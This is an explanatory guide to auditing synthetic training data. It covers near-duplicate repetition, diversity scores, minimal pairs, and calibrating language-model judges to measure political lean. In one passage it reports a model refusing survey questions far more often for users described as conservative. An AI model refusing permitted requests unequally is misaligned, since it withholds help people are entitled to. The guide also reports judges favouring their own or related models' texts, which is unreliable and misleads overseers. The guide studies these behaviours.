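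## When does repetition do harm, and when do similarity scores mislead?

A near-duplicate search produces a list of similar pairs. Whether they are a problem depends on why the texts are similar and what the dataset is for. The length of the list depends on the size of the dataset, even if the generator stays the same.

### Why separate requests give the same story

Developers usually generate a dataset through many separate requests. The model has no record of what it wrote before, so it can't deliberately avoid reusing a plot. Each request is a new draw from the same probabilities, so likely plots keep coming back.

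Suppose a generator chooses among 5,000 equally likely plots. In a set of N scenarios, the chance that a given scenario shares its plot with at least one other is about 1 − e^(−(N−1)/5,000). That is 2% for 100 scenarios, 18% for 1,000 and 86% for 10,000. The chance rises because each scenario has more others to match, even though the generator is no more repetitive.

Real generators have favourites, which make repeats appear sooner. Kazdan and colleagues describe this with an effective number of distinct meanings, which works equally well for plots:

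K = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the probabilities of the plots, and the sum of their squares is the chance that two random scenarios have the same plot. With 5,000 equally likely plots, K is 5,000. If one plot has a probability of 10% and the others share the rest equally, K drops to about 98.

Models can very strongly favour certain words. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four small models from different developers write 5,000 stories each, using one-line prompts such as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5% contained the name "Elias", and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven such words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. The four models shared most of these favoured words, so combining several generators may add less variety than hoped.

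Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes a model's output less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites studies that attribute the loss of variety to preference training, in which a model learns to give answers that raters prefer. Raters may favour familiar text. One of the cited studies found that variety survived supervised fine-tuning but fell during preference training.

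Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models' answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned a base model, which has had no such training, on 950 general examples and a few dozen metaphors. When one metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model didn't learn the comparison and still compared time to a river in 48% of its attempts. It needed five to seven copies of the example to learn it. But a single example of the image the model already used most for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining, the first and largest stage. The experiment used five topics and one 8-billion-parameter model, and preference training may well narrow the output further.

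In both accounts, the repetition comes from the model's probabilities, so sending more of the same requests won't remove it. The developer has to change what the requests ask for.

### Changing the prompt

Lingo and Chhajer compared the last 50 of 200 requests with the first 50 and found repetition rates of 4% for packaging ideas, 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 34% for exam questions. They also found that the distance between each new idea and the closest earlier one fell from 1.0 to about 0.20 within 60 requests.

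They describe this as a progressive loss of diversity, but the distance falls because the pool of earlier ideas grows. If the requests are independent and identical, the later ones can't be worse than the earlier ones, and any two groups of 50 should overlap about equally.

Their remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution, has three parts. The model estimates how likely another model would be to suggest each idea, and the program drops ideas with an estimate of 10% or more. The program also rejects near-duplicates of ideas it has already accepted. Finally, it rewrites the prompt for each request to list recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories, and to include one of four strategies, such as imagining a designer from another industry.

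The similarity filter guarantees a repetition score of zero, so the share of ideas it rejected is more informative. Changing the prompt reduced that share most where repetition was worst. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator, the filter rejected 30.1% of packaging ideas when the prompt stayed the same and 11.0% when it changed. With GPT-5 mini, the figures were 15.5% and 8.1% for exam questions, and 5.7% and 5.0% for packaging ideas.

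There is less evidence that the model's own estimates help. Lingo and Chhajer applied both filters to 1,000 packaging ideas generated without filtering. Of the 852 that the model rated as too obvious, 26 (3.1%) were near-duplicates of earlier ideas, compared with 4 of the other 148 (2.7%). The ratings were therefore of little use for finding repeated ideas, though they may identify dull ones.

### Effects on training and testing

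Training usually gives every example the same weight, so a plot that occurs 200 times in 1,000 scenarios has as much weight as 200 different plots together, which leaves less for unusual situations. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that synthetic data is most useful for rare, difficult and safety-relevant cases, such as a conversation in which someone gradually reveals something serious. A generator that follows its own probabilities seldom writes these.

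Repetition also inflates test scores when copies appear in both the training and test sets, as in the example of the paired eye scans. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the scenarios to training, a test scenario's only near-copy has an 80% chance of being in the training set. With three near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

Such copies may have inflated a score in one of Lingo and Chhajer's experiments. They trained a classifier to sort generated texts into categories and tested it on a random fifth of the same texts. Its F1 score was 83.8% on the repetitive exam questions but 12.7% on the filtered ones, a drop they attribute to having 54 training examples instead of 355. Size clearly matters, because a looser filter left 164 examples and raised the score to 44.9%. But they don't report checking for copies shared between the training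 and test sets, and the unfiltered creative-writing prompts, with 356 training examples and much less repetition, scored only 13.2%. This comparison doesn't settle whether copies inflated the score, because the subjects differ in difficulty, but keeping each scenario family entirely in the training set or the test set would have settled it.

A third problem is that the number of examples overstates how much a model can learn from them. Kazdan and colleagues derive an effective sample size, the number of unrelated texts that would give an equally reliable average training signal:

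n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

K is the effective number of meanings (here, plots), and ρ is the similarity between the changes that two texts with the same plot would make to the model. ρ is 0 if the changes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With 1,000 scenarios, 50 equally common plots and a ρ of 0.5, n_eff is 91. Generating 10,000 scenarios from the same plots raises n_eff only to 99, and it can never exceed K/ρ, which is 100.

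### Stronger models recognise more duplicates

The value of ρ depends on the model being trained. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 educational web texts and altered each in several ways, such as translating it into Chinese or capitalising every other letter. They then computed each version's gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike. A strong model therefore gets less new information from a reworded scenario than a weak one does, so a dataset that seems varied enough in a pilot with a small model may be too repetitive for a large one.

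Kazdan and colleagues also trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text drawn repeatedly from a limited pool of documents. The smallest models did about as well as with unlimited documents, but the larger ones did increasingly worse. This is weaker evidence about reworded text, since the repeats were exact copies. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise paraphrases, and they call exact copies a worst case. The larger models also trained on more text, which repeated each document more often, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

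### Why a fixed threshold changes its meaning

Adding texts to a dataset brings nearest neighbours closer together even if no text repeats another, because the space of possible texts fills up. If N texts are spread evenly over a space with d dimensions, the average gap between 1 and a text's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d).

In an invented example, d is 20 and 10,000 texts have an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.70. Each tenfold increase in the number of texts multiplies the gap by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79:

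| Number of texts | Average gap | Average nearest-neighbour similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

A threshold of 0.85 would flag only unusually close pairs in the smallest set, but in the largest it would flag the nearest neighbour of a typical text.

Kazdan and colleagues measured the real curve on samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents from a large collection of educational web pages. Up to about a million documents, the gap shrank as predicted. Beyond 10 million, it shrank much faster, so the large samples contained far more close pairs than expected from the small ones. In a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the gap departed from the expected curve at about a tenth of the sample size seen with the web pages. This suggests that the synthetic text covers a narrower range of meanings.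 However, the comparison involves only one corpus of each kind, and the web corpus had already been deduplicated, which may account for some of the difference.

An auditor who wants to compare two generators should therefore draw random samples of the same size from each. Finding all the duplicates, however, requires searching the full dataset, because a random tenth of it contains both members of a given pair only about 1% of the time. When a dataset grows a lot, the auditor should also recalibrate the threshold on newly labelled pairs.

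### What a single diversity score can miss

A whole-set diversity score summarizes a dataset's variety in one number. The simplest is the average similarity between all pairs of items, which hardly rose in the earlier example, where 80 scenarios each occurred twice.

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 100,000 short conversations, which they call SyntheticChat. They compared these with real messages from an online forum and with versions of those messages that the model had rewritten to remove toxic content. The average overlap in word pairs (ROUGE-2) was 0.012 for SyntheticChat, 0.0037 for the real messages and 0.0038 for the rewritten ones. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed several dense clusters in SyntheticChat that the other two sets lacked, even though an overlap of 0.012 seems negligible.

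Such an average can also hide much larger clusters. Suppose 10,000 conversations consist of 100 clusters of 100, with an overlap of 0.8 within clusters and 0.004 between them. Only 1% of all pairs lie within a cluster, so the average is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.004, or 0.012. This is the same as SyntheticChat's average, yet every text in the invented set has 99 near-copies. The real dataset need not look like this, and maps of this kind can exaggerate clusters, so nearest-neighbour similarities would be a useful check. The average was still informative as a comparison, since it was three times as high as for human text.

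Other scores are designed to reflect the structure of the set. The Vendi Score estimates how many distinct texts the set effectively contains. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, scaled to add up to 1. If a set of 1,000 texts consists of 20 copies each of 50 entirely dissimilar stories, its score is 50.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a score based on how far apart neighbouring texts are. Its basic form connects all the texts in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total link length. The score is a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths. A near-duplicate needs only a very short link, so it adds almost nothing to the score.

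To test this, they took 400 human-written instructions from the Dolly-15K dataset and replaced a growing share of them with close neighbours of those that remained. The size of the set and the mix of task categories stayed roughly the same.

| Share replaced | PLDiv score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 115.5 |
| 10% | 112.2 |
| 25% | 107.9 |
| 50% | 99.7 |
| 75% | 92.7 |

PLDiv followed the share of remaining originals more closely than the other scores tested, including the Vendi Score. But the replacements had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the instructions they resembled, compared with 0.11 for random pairs from the same category. They are related instructions more than near-duplicates, so the experiment mainly shows that the score falls when a dataset covers a narrower range. It also falls slowly, by 20% when three-quarters of the set has been replaced, and someone who saw only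 the score of 92.7 could not tell that anything was wrong.

By design, adding exact copies to a dataset doesn't change its PLDiv score. This makes sense for measuring coverage, but if a developer copied one scenario 1,000 times, the score wouldn't show it, even though that scenario would dominate training. The score also tends to rise with the number of texts, so it can only be used to compare sets of equal size.

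Whole-set scores are therefore best for tracking a pipeline over time, with the same embedding model and sample size each time. They don't show which texts to remove, so a drop in the score is a reason to run the pairwise search.

### Near-duplicates worth keeping

Some near-duplicates are deliberate. In a minimal pair, one fact changes and the right answer changes with it:

| Scenario | Label |
|---|---|
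| The day before the deadline, a site manager signs off a sprinkler valve that failed its pressure test. | Report it |
| The day before the deadline, a site manager signs off a sprinkler valve that passed its pressure test. | Let it go |

The two texts share 17 of 18 words, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.94. The calibration story with only the name and pronoun changed is a true duplicate, but it scores lower, at 0.90. Similarity scores can't distinguish the two cases because they don't depend on the labels.

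Minimal pairs affect training very differently from duplicates. When a logistic regression learns from word counts, each example changes the weight of every word in it in proportion to y − p. Here y is 1 for "report it" and 0 for "let it go", and p is the predicted probability of "report it", which starts at 0.5. The first valve scenario raises the weight of "deadline" by 0.5 units and the second lowers it by 0.5, so the weight doesn't change. The other shared words cancel in the same way, so the only weights that change are those of "failed", which rises, and "passed", which falls. Two copies of a "report it" story would instead raise the weight of "deadline" twice. A language model learns in a more complicated way, but minimal pairs should also help it, because the shared details no longer predict the label.

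Deleting one member of each pair removes this protection and can create a new leak. If the generator always writes the "report it" version first and the program keeps the first text of each similar pair, the program deletes every "let it go" version. The shared details, including the deadline, then appear only in "report it" texts.

The safest approach is to mark the pairs when they are written. The generator can give both texts the same pair number and record which fact changed and what each label should be. The deduplication program then compares whole pairs with one another and keeps or removes both members together. Any similarity filter used during generation has to exempt the pairs too, since a filter that rejects ideas similar to earlier ones could discard the second member immediately.

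For unmarked data, the auditor can sort the flagged pairs by label. If both texts have the same label, they are probably ordinary duplicates. If the labels differ, a person or a judge model should look for a fact that justifies the difference. If there is one, the texts form a minimal pair and should get a pair number. If there isn't, at least one label is probably wrong.

Both members of a pair should stay on the same side of every split. In another experiment, Ba and colleagues made five increasingly uniform versions of each mathematics problem's solutions and similarly kept all five in the same fold. In a test set, it also makes sense to credit a model only when it gets both members right, because a model that always answers "report it" gets half of the individual texts right.

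Minimal pairs can also become repetitive. A hundred pairs about sprinkler valves still cover one plot, so the developer should count plots as well as pairs. If every pair changes "failed" to "passed", those two words will predict the labels perfectly, and a model may learn the words instead of why they matter. The changed fact should therefore vary across pairs in both kind and wording. Half of the pairs should start from a "report it" scenario and half from a "let it go" scenario, so that any traces of editing appear equally often under both labels.

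## How can judges measure whether a dataset leans to one side?

A thousand dialogues about rent control can each have a different plot and still nearly all favour the tenant. A near-duplicate search won't detect this, because it only compares the texts with each other. To measure it, an auditor uses a language model, called a lean judge, to rate which side each text favours, and then averages the ratings over the dataset. The judge has its own biases, so most of the work is making sure that the average reflects the texts and not the judge.

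### Three ways to favour a side

A text can let one side win, give it better arguments, or describe it in kinder words:

| Kind of lean | Example that favours the tenant |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The tenant wins 800 of the 1,000 dialogues. |
| Argument | The tenant cites figures on rents and wages, and the landlord only complains about costs. |
| Wording | The tenant "explains" and the landlord "insists". |

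If the pipeline records who wins, the auditor can simply count the outcomes. Arguments and wording need a judge.

Fixing one kind of lean doesn't fix the others. A developer could have the generator rewrite 300 endings so that each side wins 500 dialogues, but the tenant would still have the better arguments in most of the dialogues. Different kinds of lean can also offset each other in a single overall rating, for example if landlords win more often but tenants come across as more likeable.

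*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) rated several kinds of slant separately. Seven open models analysed invented violations of international law, using pairs of prompts that differed only in which country was the aggressor. A judge then scored how unequally the two analyses treated the countries, from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria. Depth of argument had the highest scores, averaging 1.18 for countries in conflict or political tension. But it averaged 1.00 for fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts, so most of the difference in depth was ordinary variation between two long answers. Loaded wording was a better sign of slant, because its average score was 0.31 points higher for the countries in conflict or tension than for the other group, a larger gap than for depth.

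### The generator's own claim of balance

Developers often tell the generator to be balanced, and they can ask it afterwards whether it was, but its answer is weak evidence. If the generator treats a slight lean towards the tenant as neutral, it will write texts with that lean and then rate them as neutral. The check can't reveal the error because it shares it. The generator also usually sees one text at a time, so it can't judge the average slant of the dataset. Telling it to be balanced doesn't guarantee that it will be, either. Namjoo and colleagues found that their generator left surface cues it had been told to avoid.

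Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict their own behaviour without reasoning in writing first. The models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models could, but they named a particular word in their own upcoming answer correctly only about 55% of the time. This supports the general point that a model's knowledge of its own output is incomplete, but the experiment didn't test claims of political balance.

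A model doesn't always rate its own texts more favorably than other judges do. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared how judges graded pairs of texts for and against a position, including pairs the judges had written themselves. Google's Gemini rated its own pairs as even-handed 0.45 percentage points less often than two other judges did. Using a different model from the one that wrote the texts is still safer, although two models can share the same errors.

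### What to ask the judge

An auditor of the rent dialogues could ask the judge, "Whose arguments does this text make stronger, the tenant's or the landlord's?" The judge answers with a whole number from −3 (much stronger for the landlord) to +3 (much stronger for the tenant), with 0 for neither. To measure wording as well, the auditor asks about it in a separate run, so that neither rating affects the other.

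The sign of a slant score is important because a yes/no question about bias doesn't reveal its direction. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had three judges mark political answers for faults such as loaded wording and missing arguments. The judges marked loaded wording in most answers, even when the models had no information about the user. A thousand such marks could mean a strong lean to one side or small slips in both directions.

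A seven-level scale is probably enough for judges to rate the slant of each text. Khetan and Khetan (2026) used a scale from 0 to 20 in *PoliticsBench* and found that their judges first described a text in words like "moderate" or "strong" and then converted these to numbers. They concluded that the scale was finer than necessary. The average rating over many texts can still be a fraction, such as +0.4.

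Each level of the rating scale needs a short description, and the auditor should try the prompt on a few obvious cases first. In *Clash of Languages*, one of the three candidate judges, a Cohere model, applied the instructions for rating refusals backwards. An error like this would reverse the sign of a lean score.

The judge also needs a way to mark texts that avoid the question. Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 check the grades that Anthropic's own model, Claude, gave to pairs of political answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If evasive texts count as 0, they pull the average towards neutral and hide the lean of the rest.

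The judge shouldn't see the label or the generation prompt. A label such as "tenant wins" reveals the outcome, and a judge that reads "write a fair dialogue" may rate the instruction instead of the text. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) hid the prompt version and the name of the responding model from their judges. Fu and colleagues did show their judges the original question and a short list of facts. Facts can help a judge notice what a text leaves out, as long as they don't reveal which side the developer asked for.

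### Both orders and swapped sides

The order in which the question names the two sides can affect the rating. The auditor therefore asks about each text twice, once with the tenant first and once with the landlord first, and averages the two ratings. If naming the tenant first adds 0.4 and naming the landlord first subtracts 0.4, a text with a lean of 1.0 gets ratings of 1.4 and 0.6, which average to 1.0. Abboud and colleagues did the same with pairs of answers, putting each answer first once. Khetan and Khetan suggest also reversing the scale, so that the side with positive numbers gets negative ones, in case the judge tends to give certain numbers.

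Neither step removes a judge's preference for tenants. To measure that, the auditor can swap the sides in a finished text, so that each party makes the other's arguments, and have the judge rate both versions. If the text favours one role by m and the judge adds b to anything about tenants, the ratings are:

original = m + b

swapped = −m + b

Half the difference between the two ratings is the text's lean, and half their sum is the judge's preference. With ratings of +1.5 and −0.5, the text leans 1.0 towards the tenant and the judge's preference adds 0.5.

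Swapping the two sides works only if the text still makes sense afterwards. Two neighbours arguing about noise can easily change places, and so can the countries in *Poli-Bias*, which changed only the names. But a tenant's complaint that the rent is too high makes no sense coming from the landlord. Even with countries, a model may judge an invasion by one less plausible than the same invasion by the other because of what it associates with their names.

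When the sides can't be swapped, the developer can write a matching request for each side instead. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), models received 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions, such as requests for a persuasive essay for each side. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. This tests the generator more than the finished dataset, but it can show where a lean comes from.

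Two answers to mirrored requests always differ somewhat, so the comparison needs a baseline. Abboud and colleagues measured one by rewording only the first sentence of a prompt and keeping the countries the same. On a total scale of 0 to 15, swapping the countries added 1.24 points to this baseline for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 points for the others.

Hiding the country names from the judge hardly changed its scores, so the unequal treatment was mostly in the answers and not in the judge's view of the countries. An auditor can run the same check by replacing "tenant" and "landlord" with "A" and "B", though the arguments will often reveal who is who.

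### Leans that cancel out

Suppose a dataset covers two topics, and positive numbers mean that a text favours the political left:

| Topic | Texts | Mean lean |
|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 400 | +0.9 |
| Policing | 600 | −0.6 |
| Whole dataset | 1,000 | 0.0 |

The overall mean is (400 × 0.9 − 600 × 0.6) / 1,000, which is zero. A model trained on this data could still learn to favor left-wing positions on rents and right-wing positions on policing, so the auditor has to report the mean for each topic, with an interval around it.

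The overall mean also depends on how much weight each topic gets. If the two topics had equal weight, the mean would be +0.15 instead of zero. Anthropic weighted all its pairs equally but notes that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most in public debate.

Leans vary a lot by topic. In *Poli-Bias*, two of Alibaba's Qwen models treated the two countries in a pair much less equally when one was China. Their scores for unequal treatment were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher for these pairs than for other pairs of countries in conflict or tension. For the other five models, the difference was at most 0.55.

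Opposite leans can also cancel within a topic. If 200 rent dialogues have a lean of +2 and 200 have a lean of −2, the mean is zero but every text is one-sided. The developer may want that, for example in a collection of campaign speeches. To distinguish such a set from 400 fair texts, the auditor can also report the mean absolute lean, which is 2 here.

A judge can rate only the texts that exist, so it can't detect whether the generator refused to write for one side more often than for the other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models survey questions and a description of the user. Llama 4 Scout, an open model, refused 13.5% of the questions when the user was described as conservative and 3.1% when the user was described as liberal. If a generator did this while writing a dataset, one side would have fewer texts, so the auditor should also count failed requests by side.

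### Where is the judge's zero?

A judge's rating of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a text is neutral, though it should. The usual check is to have judges rate control texts, whose lean people have decided in advance.

Khetan and Khetan had eight models role-play political dilemmas, such as whether to support a union at work. Three judges scored the answers on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges also scored three control texts:

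| Control text | Mean score | Distance from the balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 50.1 | 34.6 to the left |
| Balanced | 15.5 | 0 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 | 77.8 to the right |

The judges clearly separated the three texts, but they scored the balanced one as substantially left-leaning. A dataset that averages +15 on this scale could therefore be neutral, and one that averages zero could lean right.

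The simplest correction is to subtract the balanced text's score from every reading:

corrected lean = reading − 15.5

This can change a conclusion. Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an average of −7.8 over 20 scenarios, which was not significantly different from zero. After the correction, its average would be −23.3, more than three standard errors from neutral. The other seven models would still be on the left, but their averages would fall from between 24.8 and 38.6 to between 9.3 and 23.1. (Another table in the paper gives somewhat different averages.)

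The auditor may need a further correction because the distances are uneven. A reading of 30 is 14.5 points to the left of the balanced text, or 42% of the way to the left-leaning text. A reading of 1 is 14.5 points to the right, but only 19% of the way to the right-leaning text. If the two outer controls are equally one-sided, the auditor can express each reading as a percentage of the distance from the balanced text to the control on that side.

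Both corrections depend on assumptions that three texts can't test:

- The balanced text has to be balanced, which is a human judgement. If it favoured the left slightly, the judges were partly right to score it above zero.
- To rescale the two sides, the outer texts have to be equally one-sided. The right-leaning control may simply have been the more extreme text.
- The judges' error has to be the same for the dataset as for the control texts. A judge could be neutral on rents and lean left on policing, or respond differently to a long dialogue than to a short essay.

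Calibration methods for judges have a similar limit in general. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes one such method, warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

Part of the 15.5 may also come from the scoring formula rather than the judges. In *PoliticsBench*, the judges score ten traits from 0 to 20, and a program subtracts 10 from each score, multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing, with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" counts as right-wing, with a weight of −1. A balanced text might get 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. Its total would be 8 × 0.875 + (−6) × (−1) = 13, a left-wing score, even though it favours neither side on any policy. Asking judges directly which side a text favours avoids this problem.

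A real audit could reasonably use perhaps 20 balanced control texts per topic, in the same format and length as the dataset's texts. People from both sides should agree that each one is fair. The spread of the judge's ratings of these texts then shows how precisely the auditor knows the zero point. Where possible, texts with swapped sides provide a second estimate of the zero point that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of balance.

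### Comparing instead of correcting

An auditor who only wants to know whether one dataset leans more than another doesn't need the zero point. If the judge adds the same error to both averages, subtracting one from the other removes it. Fu and colleagues relied on this when they measured how far a model's answers moved after it learned something about the user, assuming that the judges' bias stayed about the same throughout. In *Poli-Bias*, a second judge gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than the first but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order.

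A comparison can show that a new version of a dataset favours tenants more than the old one did, but not that either version is neutral.

Counts of texts on each side are especially sensitive to the zero point, because many texts are close to it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed politically loaded terms in questions, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", and checked how often the answer moved to the other side of the issue. For the open models, this happened in 7.8% of pairs according to one judge and 20.5% according to another. Yet each judge's average shifts differed from the panel's by only 0.09 points on a five-point scale. An auditor should therefore prefer average leans to statements such as "60% of the texts lean left".

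### Do people agree with the judges?

Two of these studies also had people rate a sample of the answers:

| | Fu and colleagues | Macmillan-Scott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 100, up to 200 words each | 200, up to 50 words each |
| How they were chosen | From the condition where the judges agreed least | Evenly across topics and two types of prompt |
| Human raters | Three volunteers from the lab, not involved in the study | Three members of the research team |
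| Human scale | −3 to +3, from left to right | Five points, from one side of the issue to the other |
| Judges' scale | −10 to +10 | The same five points |
| Combined rating | Mean of three | Median of three |
| Correlation between people and judges | 0.626 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.626 means that the human ratings account for 39% of the variation in the judges' ratings, and 0.85 means 72%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since with samples of this size the 95% intervals are about 0.49 to 0.73 and 0.81 to 0.88, which do not overlap.

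The choice of answers probably explains part of it. Fu and colleagues deliberately tested their judges on the hardest condition, in which each model knew both the user's political identity and the user's opinion. In *Poli-Bias*, a similar choice lowered agreement between the main judge and two human raters. Weighted kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.69 on a random sample, but fell to 0.50 when the researchers added an equal number of pairs chosen for strong disagreement.

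The correlation also depends on how much the texts differ from one another. Suppose the judges' ratings equal the human ratings plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, the correlation is 1.6 / √(1.6² + 1²), or 0.85. If the texts are more alike and the human ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.8, the correlation falls to 0.62, although the judges are just as accurate. Many of the answers in *Framing the Narrative* were at one end of the scale, which would have raised the correlation.

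The tasks differed too. Judging whether a 50-word answer supports military aid to Ukraine is probably easier than placing 200 words on the whole American political spectrum. The volunteers also came from a lab in Taiwan and may have known less about American politics than American raters would. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these causes mattered most.

Human raters don't fully agree with each other either. In *Framing the Narrative*, the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.77, about the same as between two judges' (0.79). One of the three people gave middling ratings more often than the others, perhaps because that person treated every hedged answer as neutral.

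A high correlation doesn't show that the judges' neutral point is right, because the correlation would be the same if they rated every text 15 points further left. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also report that the people's combined rating and the judges' combined rating were on the same side of neutral, or both neutral, for 80.5% of the answers. This is a better test of the neutral point.

These studies all rated models' answers to questions, not training datasets, so using lean judges on a dataset extends the method beyond what they tested. Training texts can be much longer than those answers, and a story can portray a landlord sympathetically without supporting his position. An auditor should therefore have people, ideally with different politics, rate a random sample of the dataset, then compare their average rating with the judge's and compute the correlation between the two sets of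 ratings.

### When balance is the wrong aim

Some critics would object to the idea of a neutral zero, because people disagree about what counts as neutral, and their disagreement is often political. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its measurements while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic writes that people have not agreed on a definition of political bias or on how to measure it.

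If the evidence strongly favours one side, a dataset that gives both sides equally good arguments misrepresents the evidence. In the workplace scenarios, for example, the case for reporting an embezzler should be stronger than the case for keeping quiet.

Anthropic's guidelines for Claude ask the model to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be factually accurate on every topic. But people can still dispute where a consensus exists, and a judge of slant can't settle that.

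The best reply is to write down the intended lean for each topic before measuring anything. The audit then measures how far the dataset departs from that target. In this invented example, positive numbers favour the tenant, and the second question assumes a place where the law requires a court order:

| Question | Intended lean | Measured lean | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should cities cap rents? | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
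| May a landlord change the locks without a court order? | +2.5 | +1.2 | −1.3 |

The dialogues on both topics favour the tenant. Those about rent caps lean too far, because they take a side on a disputed policy, while those about locks don't lean far enough, because they give the landlord a better case than the law does. If the auditor had aimed for zero slant on every topic, the changes would have made the dialogues about locks worse.

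The target can also differ by kind of lean. The law justifies giving the tenant better arguments about the locks, but not describing the landlord contemptuously, so the target for wording could still be zero.

Setting the target before measuring the lean prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that the result was what they intended, but the target may still be wrong. Someone may reasonably think that the evidence on rent caps favours one side and that the target of zero is itself a bias. If the developer publishes the targets along with the measured leans, that person can substitute a different target and recalculate the departures from it.

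## When do several judges count as independent?

Auditors often average the ratings of several judges to keep one judge's errors from looking like slant in the dataset. How much this helps depends on two kinds of independence. Each judge should be independent of the generator, because a judge that shares the generator's slant may rate slanted text as neutral. The judges should also be independent of one another, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all make.

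### Judges related to the generator

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when one model writes training data and a related model judges the result. They distinguish three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One descends from the other, because its developer fine-tuned the other model or used the other model's output as training data.
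- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The students answered questions from two benchmarks, and the three large models judged which of two students had answered better.

If the judges were impartial, GPT-4o and Gemini would give GPT-4o's student about the same win rate against Gemini's student. The preference leakage score measures how far apart the two judges' win rates are. For each student, it takes the win rate from the related judge, subtracts the average of the two judges' win rates, and divides by that average. The score is the mean of the two results. If each judge gave its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge's student 40%, each student's average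 would be 50% and the score would be (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

| Models acting as generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score compares two judges with each other, so GPT-4o and Llama could have scored near zero because both were impartial or because they had the same preferences. If they had the same preferences, adding Llama to a panel that already includes GPT-4o would add little independent judgment.

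Li and colleagues tested the other relationships with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and Mistral students:

| Relationship between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

To test descent, they trained one student on a judge's answers, then had it write the training data for a second student. The judge's preferences were almost as strong after this extra step. An auditor may not know about such a link, since developers often don't disclose what they trained a model on. The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker models, so noisier judgments may explain some of the drop.

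Asking the judge whether it recognises the texts won't reveal the relationship. Judges asked whether an answer came from their own student were right only 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, with a newer Gemini model as judge. An audit of slant can't safely do the same, because the rewriting might also remove the loaded wording that the auditor wants to measure.

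These experiments measured which answer a judge preferred, not which side it rated a text as favouring, so we can't tell from them how large the error would be for a judge of slant. The leakage was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger for subjective ones, such as writing. This is a concern because slant is also subjective.

### Judges that grade their own texts

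In *Clash of Languages*, Cohere's Command A was much more lenient with its own texts than the other two judges were, calling its own pairs of texts even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often (95% interval 9.9 to 16.4). The difference was only 0.23 points for GPT-5.4 mini, and Gemini was slightly stricter with its own texts than the other judges were.

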